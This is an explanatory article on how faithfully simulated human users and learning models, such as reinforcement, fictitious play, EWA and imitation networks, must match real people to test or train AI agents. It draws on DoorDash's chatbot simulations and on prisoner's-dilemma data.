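# How faithful models of human learners must be to test AI agents

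## Testing AI agents on simulated people

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. A growing number of agents work by dealing with people. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) lists procurement, dispute resolution and customer service among the negotiations they now handle. Before release, developers want to know how such an agent will perform with real people. One way to find out is to test it on a simulated person, meaning any model that takes a human's place. Researchers on search systems began using simulated users in the 1970s, and designers of dialogue systems began a few decades later, according to *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (Bernard and Balog, 2024). Large language models (LLMs), programs trained on huge bodies of text to produce more of it, have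 since made simulated people much easier to build.

DoorDash, an American food-delivery company, runs a support chatbot for customers whose orders arrive late, incomplete or not at all. *Inside DoorDash's one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots* (Gong and Bamba, 2026) describes how engineers used to test a change by switching it on for a small share of users, often 1%, and reading the transcripts to decide whether it was safe. Now they first test changes on customers simulated by a language model. In a check on questions about order status, the company ran 302 simulated conversations in five minutes, and the chatbot escalated 46% of them. It took seven hours to collect 175 conversations from live traffic, of which the chatbot escalated 44%.

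The figures support a weaker conclusion than the one Gong and Bamba drew from the agreement, which was that their simulated customers were representative. With samples of this size, the 95% margin on the difference is roughly nine percentage points either way. Two sets of customers can also have the same escalation rate while behaving quite differently in the conversations that lead up to it.

### Why developers use simulated people

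Developers test agents on simulated people partly to save time and money. A full test of Ask DoorDash, the company's ordering assistant, takes 400 conversations, with eight runs of each of 50 scenarios. Xu, Flores and Jain (2026) estimate in *Building Ask DoorDash (Part 3)* that these would take more than six hours if a developer typed the shopper's side by hand, and about 20 minutes with a simulated shopper. Training an agent takes far more interactions than testing one. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained an agent to design rules for sharing money within a group, and judged that doing so with live participants would have been "prohibitively costly and time-consuming".

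Simulation also protects people from the mistakes of an unfinished agent. With a food order, the worst outcome is a lost refund, but mistakes in other settings can do more harm. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, had a language model play users with depression, psychosis, mania and other vulnerabilities to test whether commercial chatbots would give replies that made their problems worse. Deliberately provoking such replies in conversations with real patients would be hard to justify.

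Simulated people also give testers more control. Xu and colleagues point out that nobody can replay a past session against a modified agent, because once the agent writes something new, the old customer's answers no longer fit. A simulated shopper can repeat a scenario with the same order history and store stock, so a change in the score is more likely to reflect a change in the agent. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way around the problem that needs no simulated person. The company takes recent real conversations, deletes the old model's reply and has the candidate model write a new one. However, the test ends before the user would have answered that reply.

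### Games, payoffs and strategies

Much of the evidence on how people respond to an agent comes from experiments with games, and the vocabulary comes from game theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as two or more players, a set of strategies for each, and their payoff functions. A payoff is what a player gets out of an outcome, in money or some other measure of value. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies what the player will do whenever they might have to choose. A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against particular strategies of the other players, and it may do badly against different ones. In a repeated game, the same players play the same game several times, so each can react to what the others did before.

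Koster and colleagues used a game of ten rounds. In each round, four players receive coins and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund is multiplied by 1.6 and divided among the players according to a sharing rule. Suppose each player receives ten coins and the fund is split equally. Each coin contributed becomes 1.6 coins, of which the contributor gets back 0.4, so in a single round a player earns the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. Yet if all four contribute everything, each ends the round with 16 coins, compared with ten if nobody contributes.

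A customer-service conversation is a game only in a looser sense. The moves are sentences, and nobody knows exactly how much the customer values a refund or how much annoyance would outweigh it.

### The test, step by step

A test on simulated people usually starts with a record of how real people behaved. Koster and colleagues had people play the investment game online, for money, and then fitted neural networks to their choices. Fitting means setting a model's adjustable numbers, called parameters, so that its choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible. The networks learned to imitate how much people contributed and which sharing rule they voted for.

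Developers should next check the model against held-out data, meaning human play that they set aside and did not use for fitting. A model with enough parameters can reproduce the games it was fitted to and still be wrong about new ones, so only a match on new games is good evidence that the model is accurate. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that developers who use language models to play customers improve the simulated user with one set of human conversations, then judge it on different users and tasks. Many developers make no such comparison. *InterviewPlayground* (2026), which tests AI interviewers, describes simulations without validation on real users as the most common kind.

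The tested agent then interacts with the model. Developers may just have it play many times and count its successes, or they may train it there with reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent acts by trial and error and shifts towards whatever raises a numerical reward. In the investment game, the agent set the sharing rule, and its reward was the imitation players' votes. Koster and colleagues then recruited new groups of people to vote between the agent's rule and rival rules, and used the new human play to update the models for another cycle.

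Companies use much the same method, with some substitutions. *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes DoorDash's version. A language model turns old support transcripts into scenarios. In one that Gong and Bamba reproduce, a polite but frustrated customer is missing three cookies and the pulled pork, suspects that the restaurant had run out and charged anyway, and cannot get the store to answer. Another language model plays this customer, while a stand-in for the company's systems supplies the order data. A language-model judge then grades the simulated conversation, pass or fail, on narrow questions such as whether the chatbot followed the refund policy.

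The engineers compare the judge's verdicts with human labels and rewrite its instructions until the two agree well enough. They then change the chatbot until its pass rate reaches a target and rerun all the tests to check whether the changes made anything else worse. Only then do they try the new version on live users in an A/B test, which compares it with the old one. In this version of the method, the engineers don't fit parameters to customers' choices, so the realism has to come from the transcripts and from whatever the language model has learned about how people complain. Warne and colleagues describe calibrating the judge but not the simulated customer.

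Some tests score agents by checking records instead of using a judge. In τ-bench, a public test of customer-service agents from the company Sierra, a language model plays a customer with written instructions, and the agent has to consult a database and follow the shop's or airline's policies. The agent succeeds if the database ends in exactly the right state and the agent's replies contained all the information that the customer's instructions called for (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in Simulation*). Sierra also sells agents, and lets its clients block a release that fails chosen simulations. According to Sierra's marketing page *Simulations*, its customers run over 35,000 tests a day.

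The simulated person is one of three kinds of model. Fitted learning rules are formulas that describe how a player's choices change with experience, usually with a handful of parameters. Imitation networks are neural networks trained to copy recorded human actions in each situation. LLM personas are large language models that developers prompt or train to answer as a described person, like DoorDash's customer with the missing cookies. The book *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes a trade-off that applies to simulated users generally. A model with a few readable parameters lets a tester see why the user behaved as it did, while a large network often predicts behavior better but explains less of it.

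### Four uses

Developers use simulated people to forecast an agent's success rate, rank agents, look for failures, and train or select agents.

A simulator can rank agents correctly and still forecast their scores badly, as a small invented example from Bernard and Balog shows. Two agents score 0.1 and 0.2 on some measure of success with real users. One simulator predicts 0.05 and 0.8, and another predicts 0.15 and 0.25. Both rank the agents correctly, but the second is off by only 0.05 for each agent, while the first gives the better agent four times its real score. A manager using the first simulator to decide whether the better agent is worth its extra cost would expect a gain of 0.75, when the real gain is 0.1.

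Often a decision depends only on how the agents rank against each other. When DoorDash considered moving its ordering assistant from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a faster language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, quality scores in the simulated sessions dropped sharply. Xu and colleagues traced the drop to instructions and data formats that the team had tuned to the old model. They fixed those, reran the test and switched once the two versions scored about the same. An error that inflated both scores equally would not have affected that decision.

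When the aim is to find failures, a simulated person only has to be someone who could exist. In one of DoorDash's scripted tests, the customer asks for an $18 refund to the original payment method. The chatbot issues $18 in store credit instead, admits the mistake when challenged and cannot reverse it. This is a fault even if such customers are rare. Weilnhammer and colleagues went further and instructed their simulated users to steer towards a safety failure, ending the conversation when one occurred. They describe these users as approximations, not calibrated copies of patients, and their results as a floor on the risk. That description is fair for the kinds of failure they found, because each transcript proves that a chatbot can produce such a reply, but it is doubtful for failure rates, because users who are looking for trouble will find it more often than most. A search that finds no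 failures doesn't prove much either if the simulated users never do the odd things that real people do.

Training ties the agent to the simulated person most closely. In RL training the agent looks for the policy (the machine-learning word for a strategy) that maximises its expected total reward. Bernard and Balog write this total so that the person's part is visible:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

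Here sₜ is the state of the conversation at step t, aₜ the agent's action, hₜ the person's action and R the reward for that step. The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. Because hₜ affects both the reward and the next state, every habit of the simulated person shapes what the agent learns, including habits that no real person has. Bernard and Balog conclude that a simulator for training should act as people act in each situation, while a simulator for evaluation should predict how well the agent will do. In their experiments, the better simulator for one purpose was not always better for the other. Selecting the best of many candidate agents by their simulated scores carries a similar risk, since the winner may have scored highest because of a quirk in the simulator.

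### People who learn during the test

People change their behaviour as they gain experience with an agent. A fixed model does not capture this, because it gives each possible reply to an offer the same probability every time that offer comes up. In a model that learns, those probabilities also depend on earlier rounds.

A simulated buyer that doesn't learn can make a test favour the wrong strategy, as an invented example shows. A negotiating agent sells to the same buyer ten times and can ask for either 80 or 60 each time. In the first round, buyers accept 80 half the time and 60 six times in ten. If the simulated buyer keeps those frequencies throughout, asking for 80 every time brings in 400 on average, and asking for 60 brings in only 360. But suppose each high ask makes the buyer warier, so that the chance of accepting 80 falls by five percentage points a round, from 50% to 5%. Asking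 for 80 every time then brings in only 220 on average, which is less than asking for 60 would. Both buyers behave the same way in the first round, so no amount of first-round data would reveal the problem.

The investment game was designed to work this way. Players received instructions about the game but had to learn each sharing rule from experience, and under equal shares their contributions fell over the rounds. An early reply can also affect the rest of a conversation. When Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced a chatbot's first seriously worrying reply with a calmer one, its later replies stayed less worrying for the five further exchanges they tracked, at least with simulated users. Users may also adapt over weeks or months to what a new model can do, which makes old conversations a poorer guide to new ones. OpenAI names this as a source of error in its replay method.

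A simulated person can match a real person's next choice but behave differently from them by the tenth round. A simulated customer can also write nothing like a real one and still give the agent the same success rate that real customers would. Whether a model of people is good enough to test an agent on therefore depends on which aspects of behavior it has to match and what it will be used for.

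## Learning rules fitted to human play

Economists developed the best-known learning rules, mostly in the 1990s, to explain experiments in which people played the same game many times. To replace a person with such a rule, a computer draws an action at random according to the rule's probabilities, plays it against the tested agent, records the result and updates the probabilities for the next round.

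### Reinforcement

Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, wanted to explain an awkward result. Game theory makes similar predictions for the three games they examined, yet people moved towards the prediction with experience in only two of them. Their reinforcement rule builds on an old finding in psychology, that actions which have paid well become more likely. Each action j has a propensity q, which is a positive number. After each round, the propensity of the chosen action rises by the payoff it earned, and the other propensities stay where they are. The chance of choosing an action is its share of the total:

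q(j, t) = q(j, t−1) + payoff in round t  (for the chosen action only)

P(j, t+1) = q(j, t) / Σₖ q(k, t)

If two actions both start with a propensity of 10 and the player earns 4 from one of them, the chance of choosing it again is 14/24, or 58%. If both had started at 100, it would be only 51%. Larger starting propensities therefore make learning slower, and learning also slows as the game goes on because the total propensity keeps growing.

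Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, began with a version with one adjustable parameter and found that it predicted better with two additions. "Forgetting" shrinks every propensity by a fixed fraction each round. "Experimentation" credits a small part of each payoff to the actions the player did not choose, which keeps their probabilities from falling to zero.

This rule asks very little of the player, who needs to know nothing about the opponent, or even that there is one.

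### Belief learning

A belief learner forecasts the opponent's next move and responds to the forecast. The oldest version is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. The player counts the opponent's past moves and treats their frequencies as probabilities. If the opponent has played R in seven of ten rounds, the player forecasts a 70% chance of R and picks the best response to that forecast.

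Fictitious play gives a move from fifty rounds ago the same weight as the latest one. Weighted fictitious play lets old observations fade, by multiplying their weight by a memory factor φ (between 0 and 1) every round:

N(t) = φ·N(t−1) + 1

b(k, t) = [ φ·N(t−1)·b(k, t−1) + I(k, t) ] / N(t)

Here b(k, t) is the forecast probability that the opponent will play k, and I(k, t) is 1 if the opponent has just played k and 0 otherwise. N(t) is the amount of experience behind the forecast, measured in rounds. The rule is ordinary fictitious play when φ = 1, and when φ = 0 it uses only the opponent's last move, which economists call best-response dynamics.

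How much of the past players remember can determine whether their play settles. In matching pennies, two players each pick L or R, and one wins if the picks match while the other wins if they differ. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) explains that if both players use fictitious play, which responds to the opponent's whole history of moves, their frequencies settle at half L and half R. If both use best-response dynamics, which responds only to the opponent's last move, they cycle and never settle.

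### Experience-weighted attraction

Reinforcement and belief learning are closely related mathematically, though they look like different theories of the mind. A belief learner forecasts the opponent's move as a weighted average of past moves and values each action at its average payoff against that forecast. This value equals the weighted average of what the action would have earned against those past moves. A belief learner therefore behaves exactly like someone who, without forecasting, scores every action on what it earned or would have earned. A reinforcement learner differs in scoring actions only on what they did earn.

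Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience‐weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, used this to build a rule that contains both. In experience-weighted attraction (EWA), each action has an attraction A, which the player updates after every round. The notation below is a common later one:

N(t) = φ(1−κ)·N(t−1) + 1

A(j, t) = [ φ·N(t−1)·A(j, t−1) + w·π(j, t) ] / N(t)

P(j, t+1) = exp(λ·A(j, t)) / Σₖ exp(λ·A(k, t))

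π(j, t) is the payoff that action j earned in round t, or would have earned given what the opponent did. The weight w is 1 for the chosen action and δ for every other action.

| Parameter | What it controls | At 0 | At the other extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ, memory | How long old payoffs count | Only the last round counts | At 1, old rounds keep their full weight |
| δ, weight on forgone payoffs | How much the player learns from actions not taken | Only payoffs actually earned count | At 1, forgone payoffs count just as much |
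| κ, growth of attractions | Whether attractions average past payoffs or add them up | Average | At 1, running total |
| λ, choice sensitivity | How strongly attractions affect choices | The player chooses at random | When very large, the player always takes the most attractive action |

The modeller must also set the starting attractions A(j, 0), which represent the player's leanings before the first round, and the starting experience N(0), which determines how firmly the player holds to them. The model reduces to weighted fictitious play when δ = 1 and κ = 0, and to a reinforcement rule with running totals when δ = 0, κ = 1 and N(0) = 1.

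The parameter κ is the least intuitive of the four. If an action pays 4 in every round and φ = 0.9, its attraction levels off at 4 when attractions are averages and at 40 when they are totals. With a choice sensitivity of 0.1 and one alternative whose attraction is 0, the player eventually chooses the paying action 60% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second.

Camerer and Ho fitted the rule to three sets of experimental data. Their estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, so people seemed to give forgone payoffs about half the weight of real ones. Their estimates of φ ran from 0.8 to 1. At 0.8, a payoff from ten rounds ago counts about a tenth as much as the latest one, and at 1 it counts equally. Estimates from other games vary more. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, cite published estimates of δ from 0 to 0.94 and of κ from 0.15 to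 0.99. A tester therefore can't look up a standard set of human parameters and needs data from the game in question or one much like it.

Critics objected that EWA has too many parameters. Its developers answered with self-tuning EWA, which leaves only λ to fit. It fixes κ at 0 and replaces φ and δ with functions of the player's experience. The function for φ keeps memory long while the opponent's recent moves resemble their whole record, and shortens it when they differ. The weight on a forgone payoff, δ, is 1 if that payoff is at least as good as the one received, and 0 otherwise. A player who has settled on the best action therefore ignores the others until one would have given a higher payoff.

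### One round, three opponents

A single round of matching pennies shows how much δ matters to a test. The simulated player wins if the two moves match, and otherwise the tested agent wins. The winner gets 4 and the loser gets 0. Both attractions start at 0, with N(0) = 1, φ = 0.9, κ = 0 and λ = 1.

In the first round the player picks L and the agent picks R, so the player earns 0, when R would have earned 4. Experience becomes N(1) = 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9. The attraction of L stays at 0, because L paid nothing, and the attraction of R becomes δ × 4 / 1.9. What happens next depends on δ:

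| Weight on forgone payoffs | Attraction of R | Chance the player picks R next | Agent's expected payoff from R again | Agent's expected payoff from switching to L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reinforcement) | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.03 | 2.97 |
| 1 (belief learning) | 2.11 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 3.57 |

In this round, an agent that repeats a winning move would earn the same against the reinforcement learner as an agent that switches after a win. Against the belief learner, the agent that switches would earn about eight times as much. RL training against the belief learner would therefore teach an agent to switch after a win, but this round would not reward switching over repeating in training against the reinforcement learner.

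Calculating the belief learner's figure from forecasts gives the same result as the table. Someone who began by thinking L and R equally likely now expects R with a probability of (0.9 × 0.5 + 1) / 1.9, or 76%. That makes R worth 3.05 and L worth 0.95. The difference, which is all that affects the choice, is 2.11.

The three versions differ only in how players respond to losing. If the player had won the first round, all three would have reacted the same way, because the action not taken would have earned nothing.

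The two learners also differ in whether their choices depend on which payoff counts as zero. Suppose the experimenter adds a bonus of 1 to every payoff. The belief learner's chance of picking R stays at 0.89, because both attractions rise equally. But the reinforcement learner has now earned 1 from L, and its chance of picking R falls from 0.50 to 0.37. In an experiment, researchers can set zero at the lowest payoff the game allows. The zero point is much less clear for a customer who gets half of a refund, because the customer might treat it as a gain or a loss.

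Another difficulty outside the laboratory is that people may never learn their forgone payoffs. In matching pennies, the player can see what R would have earned. But a customer who accepts store credit never finds out whether holding out would have produced cash, so a modeller who sets δ above 0 has to guess what payoff the customer imagines.

### Fitting a rule to recorded play

Researchers usually choose the parameters by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable. The computer starts with some trial values and goes through each person's game round by round. In every round it uses the person's real history to calculate the probability of each action, and notes the probability it gave to the action that the person took. It then adds up the logarithms:

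ln L = Σᵢ Σₜ ln P(the action that person i chose in round t)

The computer repeats this with other values and keeps those with the highest total. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. In the example above, the reinforcement learner scores −0.69 whether the person next picks R or L. The belief learner scores −0.11 if the person picks R and −2.22 if the person picks L again.

Suppose ten people are in this position and seven pick R. The total log-likelihoods are −6.9 for δ = 0, −6.2 for δ = 0.5 and −7.5 for δ = 1, so δ = 0.5 fits best. But the evidence is weak, because this result is only about twice as likely with δ = 0.5 as with δ = 0.

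Ichimura and Bracht (2001), in *Estimation of Learning Models on Experimental Game Data*, tested how the number of players and rounds affects estimates of a learning rule. They simulated players whose true parameters they knew, using a reinforcement rule in matching pennies. When the data came from a single pair, estimates of the starting preference could be far from the true value. In one set-up, the true value was 0, but the average estimate across 100 fits was −74 for games of 50 rounds and still −8 for games of 500 rounds. Starting preferences fade, so only the first few rounds carry much information about them, however long the game lasts. Five pairs playing 40 rounds each gave mostly better estimates than one pair playing 200, and Ichimura and Bracht advise experimenters to recruit more players and keep the games shorter.

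They also tried simulating whole games and searching for parameters that made these resemble the recorded ones. This gave better estimates of the starting preference, but the estimates of memory and choice sensitivity were on average between one and a half and three times as spread out as with maximum likelihood. The comparison favours maximum likelihood somewhat, because in these simulations the rule being fitted was the true one. With real people the rule is at best an approximation, and the values that best predict the next choice may not be those that generate the most realistic games.

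### Different rules can fit the same data

Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, tested whether the usual methods can identify which learning rule a player is using. He generated data from known rules and applied four econometric methods to it. All four had difficulty distinguishing the rules.

Ichimura and Bracht's algebra shows one reason. In matching pennies, a player's response to a loss depends on λ and δ only through their product. A player with λ = 1 and δ = 0.5 and a player with λ = 0.5 and δ = 1 both pick R with probability 0.74 after the loss in the example. They differ only after a win, when the first player repeats the winning move with probability 0.89 and the second with probability 0.74. If people choose almost at random, as game theory predicts for matching pennies, λ is close to 0 and the other parameters hardly affect their choices,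 so the data contain almost no information about δ.

Feltovich (2000), in *Reinforcement‐based vs. Belief‐based Learning Models in Experimental Asymmetric‐information Games*, ran a new experiment with richer games, which had several stages and gave players different information. Here too, reinforcement-based and belief-based models made qualitatively similar predictions.

Two learning rules may predict the same choices in the recorded games but different choices in the games that the tested agent will produce, so a tester can't assume that either will do. For example, if the people in the record mostly won, the data would contain little evidence of how they respond to losing, and they would lose more often to an agent that is better than their old opponents. Differences can also build up over long games. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence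 in generic games*, ran six learning algorithms, including reinforcement, fictitious play and EWA, on 1,000 randomly generated games with 20 moves per player. Cycles of best responses were associated with failure to converge under all six, but the algorithms' convergence coincided only 60% of the time on average.

One remedy is to collect data on players' beliefs as well as their choices. In *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets*, Nyarko and Schotter asked players what they expected the opponent to do, and paid them in a way that rewarded honest forecasts. A belief-learning model that used these stated beliefs predicted behaviour far better than either the reinforcement rule or EWA. This is good evidence that people respond to their forecasts. It doesn't immediately give testers a better simulated player, because the model needs a real person to state a belief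 in every round. To run it without one, testers would first have to model how people form those beliefs.

Salmon tried a similar remedy in his follow-up, *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, which used an experiment designed to gather other kinds of data. The results supported the idea that people change their decision rule as they play. If so, even a rule identified correctly from the early rounds may be wrong later. Self-tuning EWA allows for some of this, since its memory and its weight on forgone payoffs shift during the game, but only in ways built into the model.

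### Pooling people who differ

Researchers often fit one set of parameters to everybody because a single person makes too few choices to fit a rule to, but those parameters may not describe any individual. In the earlier example, suppose that half of the people are pure reinforcement learners, who pick R with a probability of 0.50, and half are pure belief learners, who pick it with a probability of 0.89. On average, about seven in ten pick R, and the best single estimate of δ is about 0.4, although everyone's δ is either 0 or 1.

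An agent that works out what kind of person it is dealing with and adapts would gain nothing from this ability against ten copies of the average player, so a test on those copies would underrate it.

Pooling also distorts the comparison between rules. Wilcox (2006) showed in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias* that when people's parameters differ, pooled estimates can be severely biased in favour of reinforcement learning over belief learning. Suppose one person picks L 80% of the time, another picks it 20% of the time, and neither learns. Together they pick L half the time, but a choice of L is followed by another L 68% of the time. If both actions usually pay something, a reinforcement rule fits this pattern well, because it makes chosen actions more likely. A belief-learning rule can't fit it, because its forecasts depend only on what the opponent did. The comparison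 would favour reinforcement, even though the pattern comes entirely from stable differences between the two people.

The remedy is to estimate how the parameters vary from person to person. For each person, the computer calculates the probability of their whole sequence of choices under many possible parameter values θ, and averages these probabilities according to how common each value is in the population, f(θ):

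L = Πᵢ ∫ [ Πₜ P(choice of person i in round t | θ) ] f(θ) dθ

The fit then gives the shape of f, and a tester can draw a new simulated person from f for every game. Cabrales and García-Fontes found that estimators that allow for hidden differences between people did better than ones that ignore them in samples of the size that experiments usually provide. Wilcox found that allowing for these differences can greatly reduce the bias even when the assumed shape of f is wrong. Ichimura and Bracht's advice to prefer many players over long games came from simulations in which everyone had the same parameters. To see how people differ, a researcher also needs enough rounds from each person.

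By 2009, the two problems had reduced interest in comparing learning rules. In *Learning and Equilibrium*, a review of the theory of learning in games, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) cited both Salmon's and Wilcox's findings as reasons for saying little about that literature. For a tester, a good fit shows that a rule is compatible with the recorded choices, but it is poor evidence that people think the way the rule describes.

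### Imitation networks

A formula can only produce patterns that someone thought to include. In EWA, choosing an action affects the chance of repeating it only through payoffs, so the rule cannot represent a person who alternates between L and R out of boredom. An imitation network, like those Koster and colleagues fitted to the investment game, can learn such habits from the data.

The simplest way to build one is behaviour cloning. The researcher turns every recorded choice into a pair, consisting of the situation x that the person faced and the action a that they took. A neural network with adjustable weights θ takes in the situation and puts out a probability for each action. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a loss:

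Loss(θ) = − Σᵢ Σₜ ln P(aᵢₜ | xᵢₜ; θ)

This loss is the earlier log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so behaviour cloning is maximum likelihood with a much more flexible formula. The computer works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Researchers usually stop when the loss on held-out people stops falling, because after that the network is memorising the people it was trained on.

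If x contains only the latest round, the network cannot represent learning. A recurrent network solves this by carrying a summary of the player's history, a list of numbers h, from round to round:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ; θ)

P(next action) = g(hₜ; θ)

Here xₜ would typically contain the player's last action, the payoff and the opponent's move. The function f updates the summary, and g turns it into probabilities. EWA has the same structure, with the attractions and N as its summary and an updating formula written by hand. A recurrent network learns both the updating formula and what the summary contains from the data.

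The summary can also reflect differences between people. After a few rounds it can show that a player tends to favour L, or rarely reacts to losses, so one network trained on everybody can still make different predictions for different people. But the summary doesn't always distinguish a lasting preference from a response to circumstances, the same confusion that biased the pooled learning rules. If an agent pays people to choose R for a few rounds and then stops, a network trained on people who chose R because they liked it may wrongly predict that the paid players will keep choosing it.

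A network is harder to interpret than a formula and needs more data. For a game with two actions, a small recurrent network that summarizes past play in ten numbers has about 150 weights, whereas EWA has four parameters plus its starting values. With records from only a few dozen players, the formula may well be the safer choice. A tester can also raise EWA's fitted δ from 0.1 to 0.9 to test whether the agent still does well against someone who learns from missed opportunities, which can't be done by changing a single weight in a network.

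During training, the network receives what the person did in every earlier round. When it stands in for a person in a test, it receives its own earlier choices and the tested agent's replies, so an odd choice in round two becomes part of its input in round three.

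## Predicting one move and reproducing a whole game

A tester can check a fitted model by having it predict a person's next move from their real history, or by having it play a whole game by itself. One-step accuracy measures how well the model predicts each next move. A wrong prediction for round five doesn't affect the prediction for round six, because the tester first gives the model the person's real round-five move. Whole-game accuracy measures how well games the model generates by itself match games that people played. In these generated games, a mistake in round five can affect every later round.

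When an agent is tested with the model, the model always continues from its own earlier moves. But one-step accuracy is easier to measure, since it needs only the recorded games, and maximum likelihood and behaviour cloning both optimise it.

### Measures of accuracy

Much of the evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* (Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, 2024) compiles data from 161 laboratory sessions in which 2,612 people made 232,298 choices in repeated versions of this game.

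The simplest one-step measure is the hit rate, the share of choices in which the person took the action the model gave the highest probability. Log-loss, the behaviour-cloning loss averaged over all choices, also accounts for the model's confidence. It is 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.69 for a coin toss between two actions.

Hit rate and log-loss can rank models differently. In their online appendix, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tested the rule that people repeat their last move. It had a hit rate of 84.6% and a log-loss of 0.43. A model that used only both players' moves from the previous round had a lower hit rate, 79.7%, but a better log-loss, 0.39, because its wrong predictions were less confident.

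Whole games need other measures, because a simulated player that draws its moves at random will not reproduce any one person's sequence. Researchers usually compare cooperation paths, meaning the share of players who cooperate in each round:

MSE = (1/T) Σₜ (simulated cooperation rate in round t − real rate in round t)²

The square root of this mean squared error gives a typical error in percentage points.

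Real groups also differ, partly by chance. Among sessions with similar, moderate incentives to cooperate, the middle 90% had average cooperation rates between 15% and 70%. In Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's simulations of these sessions, all players followed the same rule, yet the rates still ranged from 21% to 65%. A tester would therefore learn very little from comparing one simulated session with one real session.

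### Small errors that grow

After a round in which both players cooperated, people in these sessions cooperated again 96.6% of the time. If a model must use a single probability of cooperation for this situation, 96.6% gives the best log-loss. But if two simulated players each cooperate with that probability in every round, only about half of such pairs will get through ten more rounds without a defection, since 0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.50.

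Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder chose their model's parameters differently, by simulating whole sessions and looking for the values that best matched the real cooperation paths. This gave a 99.5% chance that a player cooperates after mutual cooperation, which means 90% of pairs cooperate through all ten rounds. For predicting the next move after mutual cooperation, 99.5% has the same hit rate as 96.6% but a worse log-loss (0.185 against 0.148).

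The likely reason is that some people hardly ever defect on a cooperating partner, while others often do. A model that gives everyone the average defection rate spreads the defections across all players, so cooperation ends in too many pairs.

A mistake about the first move also affects later moves in a simulated game. Nay and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Predicting Human Cooperation*, fitted a model to 168,386 decisions from 30 versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and found that a player's own previous move was the best predictor of the next one. When they made their simulated players always cooperate in the first round of a typical game, 68% of later moves were cooperative, compared with 18% when they made them always defect. In a one-step test, a wrong guess about the first move counts as only one error, because the model uses the player's real first move to predict the second.

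### A customer who repeats

A model can pass both kinds of check and still be useless for testing an agent. In an invented example, a customer buys something every week from one of two sellers, returning to the same one unless it has just overcharged her. In the recorded data, each seller overcharged at random one week in ten, so customers repeated their last choice 90% of the time. A modeller who looks only at the choices fits the rule "repeat with probability 0.9".

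This rule has a hit rate of 90% and a log-loss of 0.33. It also reproduces whole games. Because the overcharging was random, the purchase sequences it generates have exactly the same statistics as the real ones, including each seller's share of sales and the time between switches.

Now a tested agent takes over one seller, while the other carries on as before. A fair agent never overcharges and earns $1 a sale, and an exploitative agent always overcharges and earns $2. Each agent starts with the customer, and the test lasts 20 weeks.

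| | Fair agent: sales | Exploitative agent: sales | Fair agent: profit | Exploitative agent: profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real customer | 20 | 2.6 | $20.00 | $5.30 |
| "Repeat" model | 12.5 | 12.5 | $12.50 | $24.90 |

The model buys equally often from both agents because it doesn't react to anything they do. A test that counted sales would rate the agents equal, and a test that counted profit would favor the wrong one. Training an agent on this model with RL would teach it to overcharge every week.

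A model that used the last price would have had a hit rate of 100%, so a tester who tried one would have discovered the problem. With real people, nobody knows the best possible score, so 90% looks good.

The prisoner's dilemma data have a milder form of this weakness. The rule that people repeat their last move was right 84.6% of the time overall. But in about a tenth of the rounds after the first, the person had just cooperated with a partner who defected. People cooperated again in only 31% of these rounds, so the rule was wrong in the other 69%. These rounds have little effect on the overall score, but they would become common if an agent often defected on cooperative people.

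### Simulated sessions of the prisoner's dilemma

Participants in the sessions that Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder collected played a series of matches, each with a new partner. After every round, the match continued with a fixed probability c. The model has only six parameters, and its players learn only about how to open a match:

P(cooperate in the first round) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β·Δ + e)))

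Δ = c − (g + l) / (1 + g + l)

Here g is the extra payoff from defecting on a cooperator and l is the loss from cooperating with a defector, on a scale where mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. Δ is higher when cooperating is less risky. The player's experience e starts at 0. After each match, e changes by 0.182 times the player's total payoff from that match, rising if the player opened by cooperating and falling if the player opened by defecting. After the first round of a match, the chance of cooperating depends only on the previous round. It is 99.5% if both players cooperated, 35.5% if only one did and 1.2% if neither did.

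In a game with Δ = 0, a new player opens by cooperating 43% of the time. After five rounds of mutual cooperation, for a total payoff of 5, the chance of opening with cooperation rises to 66%. If the player instead defects on a cooperator in the first round and both then defect for four rounds, the total payoff is 3 and the chance falls to 31%.

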